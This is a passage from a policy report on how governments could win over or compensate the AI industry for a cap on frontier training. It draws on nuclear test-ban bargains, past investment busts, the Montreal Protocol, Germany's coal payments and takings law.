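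*Economic interests and congressional voting on security issues* acknowledges that most research has reached this conclusion but disputes it. It argues that earlier studies counted only what constituents earned by supplying the military and ignored their economic stake in the policy's goals. For example, a region that exports heavily to an ally could benefit from defending that ally even if it makes no weapons.

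The usual method may understate the effect of contracts in other ways. Researchers often calculate a member's ideology from past votes, so a senator who backs weapons to protect local jobs can look like a sincere hawk. And if a company has suppliers in 48 states, nearly every senator has some reason to support it, so researchers have few unaffected senators for comparison.

Even a small effect could have decided the 1969 missile-defence vote, but not the votes on the ABM and INF treaties, which passed by very large margins.

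### What the laboratories and the Senate got in return

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in September 1992, before anyone had worked out how to compensate the weapons laboratories. Congress had attached a nine-month moratorium to a spending bill. Physics Today notes that President George H. W. Bush signed the bill, which also funded the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator.

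The laboratories still wanted to test. A participant recalls in the Arms Control Association's *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019) that their senior staff presented a list of proposed explosions to the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, in the spring of 1993. President Clinton instead extended the moratorium and had the laboratories check ageing warheads with closer inspections, new experiments and computer simulations, under a programme called stockpile stewardship. Physics Today's *The big science of stockpile stewardship* describes this as the replacement for a strategy of "build and test".

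In August 1995 Clinton announced that he would seek a treaty banning all nuclear explosions. He said he could do so because the laboratory directors had assured him that stewardship would work (Clinton 1995, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). Six weeks later he promised to keep all three weapons laboratories (AIP 1995, *All Three DOE Nuclear Weapons Labs Win Support of President*). The stewardship programme was soon costing $4.5 billion a year.

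This helped turn some natural opponents into supporters. Senator Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico represented two of the laboratories. Government Executive (1998) quotes him as saying that the country could rely on its weapons without testing, though this would take significant effort and support from both parties.

The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it three years later, with 48 votes for and 51 against. Opponents doubted that inspectors could detect every test and that simulations could replace explosions. The laboratories' funding also looked uncertain. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decline of the Nuclear Stockpile* reports that a House attempt to cut $600 million from stewardship had badly shaken the laboratories' directors. The moratorium on nuclear testing continued despite the vote.

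President Obama made a similar bargain in 2010 for New START, which capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each. Republican Senator Jon Kyl demanded more money for the nuclear weapons complex, and the administration promised about $85 billion over ten years. Kyl voted against the treaty, but 13 other Republicans supported it and the Senate approved it 71–26.

Such bargains can strengthen the industry that a limit is supposed to restrain. Medalia warned in 2009 that some supporters of the test ban could see new safeguards as a step away from disarmament, because they would sustain America's nuclear weapons programme. New START expired in February 2026, but the modernisation has continued. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office expected American nuclear forces to cost $946 billion over ten years. The bargain of 2010 explains only a small part of this spending, much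 of which is due to ageing weapons and growing Russian and Chinese forces.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A weapons company depends mainly on one customer, the government, which can cancel one order and offer another. According to a discussion on Lawfare, the Pentagon told company executives in 1993 that it wanted one bomber maker instead of three and two helicopter makers instead of four, and left them to decide who would merge or close. The government had also put much of its capital into the industry. At the 1977 hearings, Northrop's chairman, Thomas Jones, urged it to sell the defence plants and equipment it still owned.

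AI companies sell to millions of customers and own or rent their own chips. The United States saved money by cancelling battleships, but a government that capped frontier training would have no such savings and might lose tax revenue. It would also find it harder to replace the companies' lost sales than those of a defence contractor, unless it became a very large buyer of computing or paid the companies compensation.

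AI companies might need less help than weapons makers did, because a cap on training alone would leave most of their equipment free for inference. Weapons makers had more trouble finding other work. Kurth told Congress that General Dynamics lost so much money on a civilian airliner that it needed the F-111 contract to avoid bankruptcy. Lockheed later needed government loan guarantees after trying to build an airliner of its own.

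Some defence companies have depended less on a single customer. Ashbrook Center's *Why America's Defense Industrial Base Can No Longer Build What It Needs* says that before the fall of the Berlin Wall, most defence spending went to companies that also sold to civilians. Northrop, for instance, made the main fuselage of the Boeing 747. Such companies could survive a cancelled weapon more easily, much as Alphabet could survive a limit on AI more easily than Anthropic.

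The Joint Chiefs could also accept treaty limits on American missiles because the Soviet Union accepted limits on its own, and satellites could help check that it complied. No AI agreement yet offers the military similar assurance about a rival.

Frontier developers may have more in common with weapons laboratories than with contractors. A test ban stops the experiments designers learn from but leaves existing bombs in place, much as a training cap would leave existing models running. Governments also depend on developers' expertise to judge whether a limit is safe and can be verified, which gives developers influence even if they spend nothing on lobbying.

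An AI version of stockpile stewardship might pay developers to study and secure existing models instead of training larger ones. That could appeal to many of their researchers. But the weapons laboratories had no shareholders expecting profits to grow, so a research budget that was enough for Los Alamos might not satisfy Anthropic's investors.

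## What past investment busts did to regulation

Investors could stop funding frontier AI before any government limits it. AI shares fell steeply in October and November 2026. A longer slump could leave the industry too weak to fight an international limit, or it could make governments keen to protect what remained. Earlier investment busts had both effects.

### Four busts and the rules that followed

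| | British railways, 1845–50 | US railways, 1873 | Telecoms and dot-com firms, 2000–02 | Banks, 2007–09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who lost | Shareholders, many of them middle class | Shareholders, workers and bondholders, many of them European | Shareholders, lenders and telecoms workers | Bank shareholders, homeowners and workers in many countries |
| Who got help | Companies that Parliament let abandon unbuilt lines | Bankrupt railways that the courts kept running | Very few, though France supported France Télécom | Banks, insurers and carmakers |
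| Main new rules | Standard accounts and stricter audits | National regulation of freight rates | Stricter audits and personal liability for executives | Higher capital requirements for banks |
| Time from crash to rules | About 20 years | 14 years | About 2 years | About 2 years |
| International? | No | No | Only for foreign companies listed in the US | Yes |

British railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. Investors had paid a small deposit and owed the rest in instalments, so many had to keep paying for lines they no longer wanted. Construction continued, and the network more than doubled in those five years. In 1849 George Hudson, the best-known railway promoter, fell from power after shareholders found that he had paid dividends out of capital. A House of Lords committee proposed stricter audits that year, but Parliament didn't tighten the rules until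 1867, after another financial crash.

The American crash of 1873 began when the bank Jay Cooke & Company couldn't sell enough bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway. Dozens of railways went bankrupt. Several Midwestern states had already begun to cap freight charges, and the depression that followed the crash helped the railways oppose the caps. They argued that Wisconsin's 1874 law was scaring away investors, although few investors were paying for new lines anywhere, and the state repealed most of the law in 1876. The crash probably had little to do with Congress's decision to begin regulating rates in 1887, which came soon after the Supreme Court had stopped states from regulating traffic that crossed their borders.

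Congress acted much faster after the dot-com crash, mainly because of fraud. The Nasdaq share index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was a response to accounting scandals at the energy trader Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. It made executives vouch for their companies' accounts and created a regulator for auditors. The Senate approved the final version 99–0, four days after WorldCom filed for bankruptcy. Telecoms rules became looser in 2003, when the Federal Communications Commission decided that phone companies needn't share new fibre lines to homes with competitors, partly to encourage phone companies to invest again.

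None of these rules limited how much track or fibre a company could lay. Basel III, a 2010 international banking standard, came closest. Banks previously needed at least $2 billion of common equity (shareholders' money) for every $100 billion of assets, weighted by risk. Basel III raised this to $4.5 billion plus a $2.5 billion buffer. A bank with $7 billion of equity could hold $350 billion of these assets under the old minimum, but can hold only $100 billion if it keeps the full buffer.

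Basel III restrains lending, which was both the banks' business and the cause of the 2008 financial crisis. If an AI bust came from too much borrowing, the equivalent rule would restrict loans to data centres but not the training of AI models. Basel III also isn't a treaty, and each country has to put it into its own law.

### Whether AI is in a bubble

Economists usually say that an asset is in a bubble when its price is higher than its future cash flows can justify. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, write this as:

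price = fundamental value + bubble

Nobody can observe a company's fundamental value. If analysts think a company is worth $1 trillion and its market value is $1.5 trillion, the difference could reflect a bubble or growth that the analysts missed. Wang and Chen make no estimates of their own, but conclude from other people's evidence that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some places. They worry more about speculative data centres and highly valued private developers than about profitable chip makers.

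The best evidence against a general bubble is that customers are paying. Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled to $115.8 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Stocks Are In Their Deepest Reset Yet* (2026), which summarises a note by the Indian brokerage JM Financial. The German article *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026) reports that third-quarter cloud revenue grew 103% at Google, 48% at Microsoft and 39% at Amazon. In Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026), investment analyst Nicholas Mersch says that customers are using the new capacity, unlike in the dot-com era.

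The best evidence for a bubble is where the money comes from. In the third quarter, capital spending exceeded operating cash flow at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. JM Financial also points out that Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's data-centre leases and holds $47.9 billion of stakes in private companies. If Nvidia invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it all on Nvidia chips, Nvidia's sales rise by $10 billion without any money from outside customers. Equipment makers such as Lucent financed their customers similarly before the telecoms bust, and lost heavily when those customers failed.

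Alphabet lost about $500 billion of its market value in one day after the October results. Amazon fell about 7% in after-hours trading despite its fastest cloud growth in almost five years, while Microsoft, which had spent less than expected, rose about 4%. Alphabet's fall had other causes besides spending. International Business Times' *Alphabet Stock Plunges 13% in Worst Day Since IPO* (2026) attributes much of its profit shortfall to a paper loss on SpaceX shares, and search advertising also disappointed investors.

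The rout deepened in November. On the 25th, an index of American chip shares stood more than 43% below its June record, and Anthropic's shares traded as low as $73.85, below their offer price of $83. The yield on bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reached almost 18% (CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026)). At that rate, borrowing another $1 billion would cost about $180 million a year in interest.

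Share prices then partly recovered. By 1 December Anthropic's shares were above $110, though Nvidia's were still about 34% below their October peak (The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026)). Construction hadn't stopped. JM Financial's note puts the four largest builders' spending at $935 billion in 2027, 28% more than in 2026. The bubble debate is therefore unresolved. Share prices can fall a long way before companies stop building, as they did in Britain in the 1840s.

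### How a bust could make limits easier

A bust reduces what owners would lose from a limit. In the earlier example, a $10 billion cluster would earn $12 billion over its life, or $8 billion if a limit banned frontier training. Suppose the owner has borrowed $5 billion against it, and a bust halves the price of computing.

| In billions of dollars | Before the bust | After the bust |
|---|---|---|
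| Cluster's earnings without a limit | 12 | 6 |
| Cluster's earnings under a training limit | 8 | 4 |
| Owner's loss from the limit | 4 | 1 |
| Lender's loss from the limit | 0 | 1 |

The total loss falls from $4 billion to $2 billion. But the lender now has a reason to oppose the limit, whereas before the bust it would have been repaid with or without one. A bust could therefore replace one strong opponent with two weaker ones, and the lender may be a bank that governments are afraid to let fail.

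Companies might also have less money for politics, though some donors would be affected more than others. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spend so little on lobbying compared with data centres that they could easily keep it up. Venture capitalists and AI founders, who fund much of the election spending, would probably cut back sooner. The largest AI election networks had already become more cautious before the November slump. According to The Intercept, as cited by HR NEWS, they cut spending once they realised how much the public disliked data centres.

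Falling prices can discredit an industry's leaders, especially when a scandal comes out at the same time. Governments responded to earlier investment busts with measures that were closer to investigating companies' accounting than to restricting the technology itself.

A bust could also slow the race between countries. Leicht's example of the Washington Naval Treaty suggests that governments negotiate more readily when competing has become too expensive. JM Financial found similar losses in the United States and China in November, with the American chip index down 40.1% from its 2026 peak and China's STAR 50, an index of technology companies, down about 40%. But if American investors withdrew while Beijing kept funding Chinese developers, Washington might replace the lost private money to avoid falling behind.

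### Rescues, open and hidden

The idea of a government rescue became controversial in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said a federal "backstop" could help companies finance AI chips. She withdrew the word within hours. Sam Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, though it had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories. Later that month, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez told a House hearing that Congress shouldn't consider a bailout if the bubble burst (Common Dreams' *Ocasio-Cortez Says ‘We Should Not Be Entertaining a Bailout’ of AI Industry*).

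On 29 October 2026, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced a House resolution against bailing out AI companies. It would put the House on record against emergency lending and new capital for failing firms, and in favour of helping workers and retirees instead. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* quotes a draft that also rules out "exceptional regulatory support". Senator Adam Schiff planned a similar resolution in the Senate, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026). Some conservatives agree. Townhall's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026) argues that companies take more care when they don't expect a rescue.

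These resolutions aren't binding, and legislators can change their minds quickly in a crisis. On 29 September 2008, the House rejected a $700 billion rescue of the financial system. American shares fell almost 9% that day, and the House passed a revised bill four days later.

A rescue could give the government a larger financial interest in AI than it has through its stake in Intel. President Trump lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, who had resigned over the affair, and the board did so after 11 days. *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss*, a German market report, says Trump has also raised the possibility of a state stake in Nvidia. This would hardly be a rescue, since Nvidia remained highly profitable, but it suggests that the administration might readily become a shareholder in a large AI company that was failing.

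But state support doesn't always protect an industry from regulation. The British government owned most of the Royal Bank of Scotland when it passed a law in 2013 making large banks separate ordinary banking from riskier business. In May 2009, while General Motors and Chrysler depended on federal loans, carmakers agreed to drop lawsuits against California's emissions standards and accept similar national ones. California's rules already threatened them, so the loans may not have been the main reason. Still, a company that needs public money can't easily refuse conditions, and a government could ask an AI developer to accept a training cap in return for support.

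Governments can also help an industry by loosening its rules, which costs them little upfront. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, by Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, calls this a "covert" bailout, a term from the law professor Cheryl Block. The article gives two examples from November 2026. The Senate passed a bill that would make it easier to build data centres and their energy supply, and the White House urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. The administration wanted lighter regulation before share prices fell, so the slump may not have caused either measure. But a bust would also let supporters present such measures as a way to save jobs.

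### Cheap chips and lost urgency

A bankrupt company's equipment usually passes to new owners. Global Crossing spent billions of dollars on a worldwide fibre network before it went bankrupt in 2002. A Singaporean company then bought a 61.5% stake for $250 million. A Hong Kong company had withdrawn from the deal after American officials raised security concerns.

AI chips lose value much faster than fibre, but a wave of bankruptcies could put many fairly new ones on the market at once. Inspectors could still manage to check the sites if a few large cloud companies bought the chips, but governments would find it harder to verify a cap on training if hundreds of smaller buyers did. The shortage of sites with enough power would keep many of the chips together, and export controls could exclude some buyers.

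A bust could also persuade people that frontier AI was overrated and no longer needs a limit. Falling share prices are poor evidence for that conclusion. The internet kept spreading after the dot-com crash of 2000, and the surviving companies benefited from cheap fibre. AI developers could likewise keep improving their models with cheap chips while public attention moved elsewhere.

### Financial crises and safety crises

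Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about crises. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, from the research institute Chatham House, they argue that rapid international progress may become possible only when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious for governments and companies to ignore. A highly visible shock can make leaders cooperate and stop opponents from blocking a decision, but only for a limited time.

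The 2008 financial crisis is one of the main examples. It hurt all the major economies at once, experts understood how it had spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act. Governments turned the G20 into their main forum for economic cooperation and created the Financial Stability Board to watch for risks to the financial system. The United States and China both adopted the Basel III banking standards.

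Wilkinson and colleagues don't claim that a crisis guarantees good rules, or any agreement at all, and they include two less successful cases. The 2017 WannaCry cyberattack infected over 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day but produced few international rules, because no institution had authority over the problem. Countries also responded to COVID-19 in very different ways, even though the World Health Organization already existed.

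A crash in AI investment would probably meet one of Wilkinson and colleagues' conditions, since it would hurt both American and Asian companies. But the authorities ready to respond would be financial ones, and they would ask who had borrowed too much. Nobody has comparable authority over frontier training. The AI crises that Wilkinson and colleagues describe, such as autonomous weapons crossing red lines or AI failures freezing financial markets, all involve AI systems causing harm, whereas an investment bust could happen while the models were working as intended.

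After the financial crash of British railways in the 1840s, accounting rules took about 20 years to follow. In June 1889, runaway carriages near Armagh killed about 80 people, and within three months Parliament passed a law requiring automatic brakes and safer signalling for passenger trains. Railway inspectors had recommended both for years. Unlike the crash, which left investors with losses, the accident exposed a specific technical failure that Parliament could fix.

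American politicians reacted to AI similarly in 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act followed the Hugging Face break-in, while fear of a bubble led to resolutions about bailouts. None of these measures had passed by the start of December, so they show only what kind of rule legislators propose in response to each problem.

Safety crises don't always lead to strict limits either. Within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, governments agreed on two conventions, one on warning other countries of a nuclear accident and one on helping countries respond, but neither limited the building of reactors.

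### When each outcome is likelier

A bust by itself would probably lead to rules on accounting and lending, and make little difference to limits on frontier training. Whether it helped or hurt those limits would depend mostly on these conditions:

| | Limits become easier | Limits become harder |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the losses | Shareholders and venture funds | Banks, pension funds and electricity customers |
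| How governments help | They attach safety conditions to any support | They buy shares or loosen rules |
| The race with China | Both countries cut spending | Only one does |
| Surplus chips | A few large data centres keep them | Many smaller buyers get them |
| AI incidents | A serious one happens at about the same time | None does, and public interest fades |
| What people blame | Reckless developers | Regulation |

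Wang and Chen think losses would spread mainly through share prices, corporate spending and data-centre loans, because households haven't borrowed heavily to invest in AI as they did to buy homes before 2008. If they're right, an AI bust would look more like 2000 than 2008, with less pressure for a rescue but also less pressure for governments to act together.

Companies may already be able to blame regulation for some of their losses. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AI shares fell in early November after midterm voters backed limits on data centres. JM Financial names political resistance to building as one of three causes of the wider slump. The companies could tell Congress in 2027 that new rules would drive away the remaining investors, as the railways told Wisconsin in the 1870s.

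## Agreements that paid or won over the affected industry

A government can weaken an industry's opposition to a limit without waiting for a bust. It can pay the owners, give them time to adjust, or use co-option, which means designing the rule so that part of the industry gains from it and supports it. Nobody seems to have tried any of these with a binding limit on frontier AI, but governments have used them with limits on refrigerants, power plants and fishing boats.

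### The Montreal Protocol and DuPont

Companies once widely used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, opposed limits for most of the next decade. But it came to support the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that began to phase CFCs out.

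The protocol gave companies time. Industrial countries had to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments required them to stop almost completely by 1996, with exemptions for uses without a good substitute, such as asthma inhalers. Members couldn't trade CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a country that refused to join would lose suppliers and customers. Developing countries got ten extra years, and from 1990 a fund paid their extra costs. If a refrigerator factory cost $5 million to convert and the change saved $1 million in running costs, the fund could pay the remaining $4 million.

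The fund didn't pay the large Western producers, but the limit could raise their profits. The US government divided production rights among existing producers according to how much each had produced in 1986. If a company made a profit of $100 a tonne on 100 tonnes, and the limit halved its output but tripled its profit per tonne, its total profit would rise from $10,000 to $15,000. Congress began taxing CFCs in 1990, which took back some of this windfall.

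Historians disagree about whether DuPont accepted regulation because it had substitutes or developed substitutes because it expected regulation. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont saw a chance to sell more profitable chemicals. Some European officials had suspected this at the time. Edward Parson's 2003 history of the treaty gives more weight to the prospect of regulation. DuPont had largely stopped its research on substitutes around 1980, when new limits looked unlikely, and resumed serious work in 1986, when they looked likely again.

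The order of events suggests that regulation mattered a great deal. DuPont endorsed some international limit on CFCs in September 1986, but in early March 1988 it was still rejecting calls to stop producing them. It agreed to stop later that month, after a scientific panel had confirmed that the ozone layer was thinning. Governments had already signed a treaty to halve CFC use.

DuPont could also afford to accept limits on CFCs, because they brought in only about 2% of its revenue and it could sell the substitutes to the same customers. Anthropic earns nearly all its revenue from frontier models. If it stopped training new ones, it would have only its existing models to sell.

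### Germany's payments for coal and nuclear power

In 2020 Germany passed a law to stop burning coal for electricity by 2038. It negotiated with the main owners of lignite plants, RWE and LEAG, and promised them billions of euros. For hard coal, it held auctions in which owners named the payment they would accept to close a plant. The ceiling in the first auction was €165,000 per megawatt, but the average winning bid was about €66,000. Owners who held out faced lower ceilings in later auctions and eventually closure without payment. One winning bid was for Vattenfall's Hamburg plant, which had opened only five years earlier and was the subject of the company's 2009 treaty claim.

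Critics said the lignite payments were too generous, because rising carbon prices would have closed many of the plants anyway. Germany later made part of LEAG's payment depend on whether its plants would still have been profitable.

The government also promised coal regions up to €40 billion by 2038 for railways, research institutes and new businesses. Older miners and plant workers who lost their jobs could get payments until they retired. These measures helped people who didn't own power plants but had good reason to oppose closing them.

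The nuclear exit was less orderly. A 2002 law had capped the electricity each reactor could still produce. In late 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government reversed the extension and set a closing date for every reactor. The companies sued, and Vattenfall also brought a claim under an investment treaty.

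In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that Germany could close the reactors without paying their full value. But the court said some companies deserved compensation for part of the electricity that the 2002 law had allowed them to produce and that they no longer could. It also said companies deserved compensation for money they had invested during the few months when they could rely on the extension of reactor lifetimes. Germany settled the disputes in 2021 for billions of euros. The government owed more because it had reversed its policy twice within a year.

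### How the promise of a buyout can encourage building

When there are too many boats for the available fish, governments sometimes pay owners to scrap boats. In 2005 the economists Colin Clark, Gordon Munro and Rashid Sumaila showed how this can backfire, because owners who expect a buyout have a reason to build more boats first. The benefits can also shrink afterwards. American auditors reported in 2000 that after a buyout in New England, other owners began fishing again with boats that had been idle.

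Something similar happened under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty. Factories could earn credits for destroying HFC-23, a greenhouse gas they produced as waste while making a refrigerant. The credits could be worth more than the refrigerant, and some factories seem to have produced extra HFC-23 in order to destroy it.

AI companies would face the same temptation. The training cluster in the earlier example costs $10 billion, would earn $12 billion over its life, and would be worth $1 billion if a limit idled it. If the company expects a 30% chance of such a limit soon after it builds, the cluster's expected value in billions of dollars is:

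without compensation: 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 1 = 8.7

with a refund of the purchase price: 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 10 = 11.4

The company would spend $10 billion on the cluster only if it expected to be compensated. The promise of compensation works like free insurance for the company, with taxpayers carrying the risk.

A cut-off date can prevent this. The Montreal Protocol's fund refused to pay for converting factory capacity that companies installed after July 1995.

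### When the law requires payment

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use. If the government seized a company's chips, it would almost certainly have to pay. If it only restricted their use, whether it had to pay would depend on tests described in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026). A rule that removes all of a property's economic value can automatically count as a taking, though judges disagree about whether this applies to anything except land. Otherwise, courts consider how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset reasonable expectations, and how closely the rule resembles a seizure.

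A cap on frontier training would probably require no compensation under these tests, because the chips could still run existing models. Even an order to idle the chips might not require it. During the Second World War, the US government closed gold mines to free workers for more urgent mining, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that it owed the owners nothing. In 2002 the court held that a temporary halt to building around Lake Tahoe wasn't automatically a taking, which would help a government defend a pause. The court did require payment in a 1951 case, but there the government had taken over a coal mine to keep it running.

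A case in Texas is testing how far these rules protect data-centre investors. In May 2026 Hill County imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centres. According to K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026), a company with rights to buy 800 acres there sued for $100 million, claiming that the moratorium had made those rights worthless. The law firm thinks the company's strongest argument may be that Texas counties have no power to impose a moratorium. Local bans and restrictions were blocking or delaying an estimated $64 billion of projects by August, according to McGuireWoods, so a ruling that the county owed compensation could encourage many similar claims.

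Inspections could lead to a different kind of claim. AI companies protect their model weights mainly as trade secrets, which the Supreme Court has treated as property and which lose legal protection once they become public. Musser describes how an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their formulas and gave them no way to claim compensation. Showing weights to inspectors under strict secrecy should carry less legal risk than publishing them.

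German constitutional law also distinguishes expropriating property from restricting its use. In the nuclear case, the court held that expropriation requires the state to acquire the property. A ban on using it is therefore not expropriation, but the state may still owe compensation if the ban burdens the owner unfairly.

Foreign investors may have additional protection under investment treaties. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout*, which advertises the law firm's services in investment disputes, cites a count of at least 2,608 investment agreements in force. Many let a foreign investor take the host government to an international tribunal, which normally awards money and leaves the law in place. Some protect lenders as well as owners. The firm considers government measures most vulnerable to claims when they are retroactive, discriminatory or disproportionate, or break a specific promise.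 An American company can't use these treaties against the United States, but it might use one against another country that limited its data centres.

Governments could reduce the number of successful claims in several ways:

- They could apply the limit to every developer and give notice before it takes effect.
- They could restrict what chips do without taking possession of them, and leave other profitable uses open.
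- They could set a review date for any complete halt.
- They could send claims to an arbitration panel first. Musser notes that the Supreme Court accepted such a system for pesticide companies' secrets.
- They could avoid promising investors that the rules won't change, and agree in the treaty itself to exclude investment claims over the limit.

### Terms that a limit on AI could offer

| Term | Who gains | What it costs | How someone could abuse it |
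|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off date for compensation | Taxpayers, and owners who built before it | Little public money, but later investors carry the risk | Companies rush to build or backdate their orders |
| Purchase of idle chips | Owners and their lenders | Up to hundreds of billions of dollars | Owners sell nearly worthless chips at a high price |
| Permission to keep running existing models | Developers, cloud companies and customers | Inspections | Companies disguise training as inference |
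| Phased caps | Developers with training runs under way | More time at risk from dangerous models | Companies lobby to delay each step |
| Guaranteed public demand | Data-centre owners, researchers and public services | A yearly bill | Suppliers overcharge the government |
| Shared access to benefits | Countries and companies without frontier models | Lost exclusivity for leading developers | Recipients copy the models, or suppliers threaten to cut them off |

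A cut-off works best if it takes effect on the day the government announces it, since advance notice would start a rush to build. The government also has to keep to the date, because companies will keep building if they expect Congress to move it later.

A government could buy idle chips through auctions like Germany's for hard coal, choosing the owners who asked for the least. It might pay less after an investment bust. *After the AI Crash* (2026) proposes that Congress turn stranded data centres into a public cloud and fund AI research that companies may stop funding. This would combine a purchase with government demand, but the public cloud could become a new competitor in frontier training unless the limit also covered it.

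Guaranteed demand could be expensive. By Epoch AI's figures, a one-gigawatt campus needs about $7.8 billion a year to break even on its equipment and buildings. Guaranteeing this for ten campuses would cost the government about $78 billion a year, minus whatever it would have spent on computing anyway.

Phased caps are harder to design for AI than for CFCs because the same amount of computation produces better models over time, whereas the damage from a tonne of a given CFC doesn't depend on when it is released. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that developers need only a third as much computation each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a training run of 10 units in two years' time could match one that takes 90 units today. A cap would have to shrink by two-thirds every year to hold capability steady,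 unless governments also restricted research.

The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* describes access to nuclear power under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a sort of compensation for countries that agreed not to build nuclear weapons. An AI agreement could similarly offer members access to today's models for medicine or science.

### A rough estimate of what a buyout would cost

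The table uses capital spending to estimate roughly what it would cost, in billions of dollars, to buy all the computing equipment of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at the end of 2026. The estimates rest on three assumptions: two-thirds of the spending went on such equipment, companies write it off in equal parts over five years, and the 2026 purchases are still worth their full price.

| Year | Capital spending | Computing equipment | Share not yet written off | Value left |
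|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 155 | 103 | 40% | 41 |
| 2024 | 250 | 167 | 60% | 100 |
| 2025 | 416 | 277 | 80% | 222 |
| 2026 | 730 | 487 | 100% | 487 |
| Total | 1,551 | 1,034 | | 850 |

The $850 billion total is close to what the United States spends on its armed forces in a year. The estimate is inflated by Amazon's warehouses and by servers that don't run AI, but it leaves out other owners such as Oracle and xAI. It also leaves out buildings and purchase commitments, which at Alphabet alone exceed the whole estimate.

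Waiting would quickly reduce the cost of compensation. If the government paid only for equipment bought by the end of 2026 and let companies use it until the end of 2029, about $250 billion would be left to compensate.

Compensating companies for a cap on training alone would cost far less than a full buyout. The $10 billion cluster in the earlier example could recover $8 billion by serving existing models, so the refund would be the remaining fifth of its price. Companies don't publish what share of their equipment they use for frontier training. If it were a quarter, refunding a fifth of that equipment's price would cost about $43 billion, or more if inference prices fell.

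These sums would repay only past spending. Anthropic and Nvidia have more to lose in future sales, so they could still oppose a limit even if the government paid every data-centre owner in full.

### What draft AI treaties say about owners' losses

The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, is unusually detailed about who could keep and use AI chips. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the agreement's main purpose is to reduce the risk of human extinction. Compensation is a small part of the agreement, though MIRI acknowledges in the draft that it would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

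Under MIRI's draft, anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips provide, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware at a monitored site. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models. They could also adapt those models slightly, using up to a tenth of the computation the draft allows for training a new one.

Governments could offer to buy chips, subsidise electricity for owners who moved their chips, and buy broken chips cheaply so that nobody repaired them. But MIRI expects these offers to help most with clusters of about 16 to 100 chips, and does not propose using them to find clusters of 10,000 or more. The offers are therefore aimed at universities and small companies, which have much less political influence than Amazon or Microsoft. MIRI does suggest that the United States could use its power to take property, with compensation, to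 bring chips together.

Two other provisions could cost large companies much more. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify, and a council led by the United States and China could limit how many AI chips manufacturers made each year. Neither provision mentions compensation. The draft would also ban sales of AI chips to countries outside the agreement unless the coalition approved them, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs.

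Other proposals also focus on small owners or sharing benefits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests tax incentives or help with infrastructure for universities and start-ups that move their chips into large data centres. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) cites a plan for an international organisation that would enforce a moratorium above a set amount of computing and let people around the world benefit from safe AI systems.

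### Objections to paying

Compensation can reward the people who profited from the harm. Colgan and colleagues compare climate policy with the abolition of slavery, when the British Parliament paid slave owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's yearly spending, and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. Voters could reasonably object to paying some of the world's richest companies to stop doing something dangerous. The resolutions against an AI bailout suggest many politicians would object too. A supporter of compensation could reply that the alternative may be worse, since in the United States bargaining over slavery failed and led to civil war.

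Jessica Green, one of Colgan's co-authors, criticises carbon pricing, offsets and other policies that accommodate the owners of fossil-fuel assets. Her book, as summarised by Champatsingh (2025) in *Existential Politics*, proposes using tax, finance and trade rules to weaken those owners and create new owners of green assets. A similar approach to AI might support companies that sell security, audits or specialised medical models. These companies would benefit from some limits on frontier AI, but would take years to become as influential as Nvidia.

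Owners may also refuse a fair offer because they expect a better one later, a point Colgan and colleagues make about polluters. Waiting is riskier for chip owners than for coal mine owners because chips lose value quickly. A government that raised its offer every year would still encourage owners to wait.

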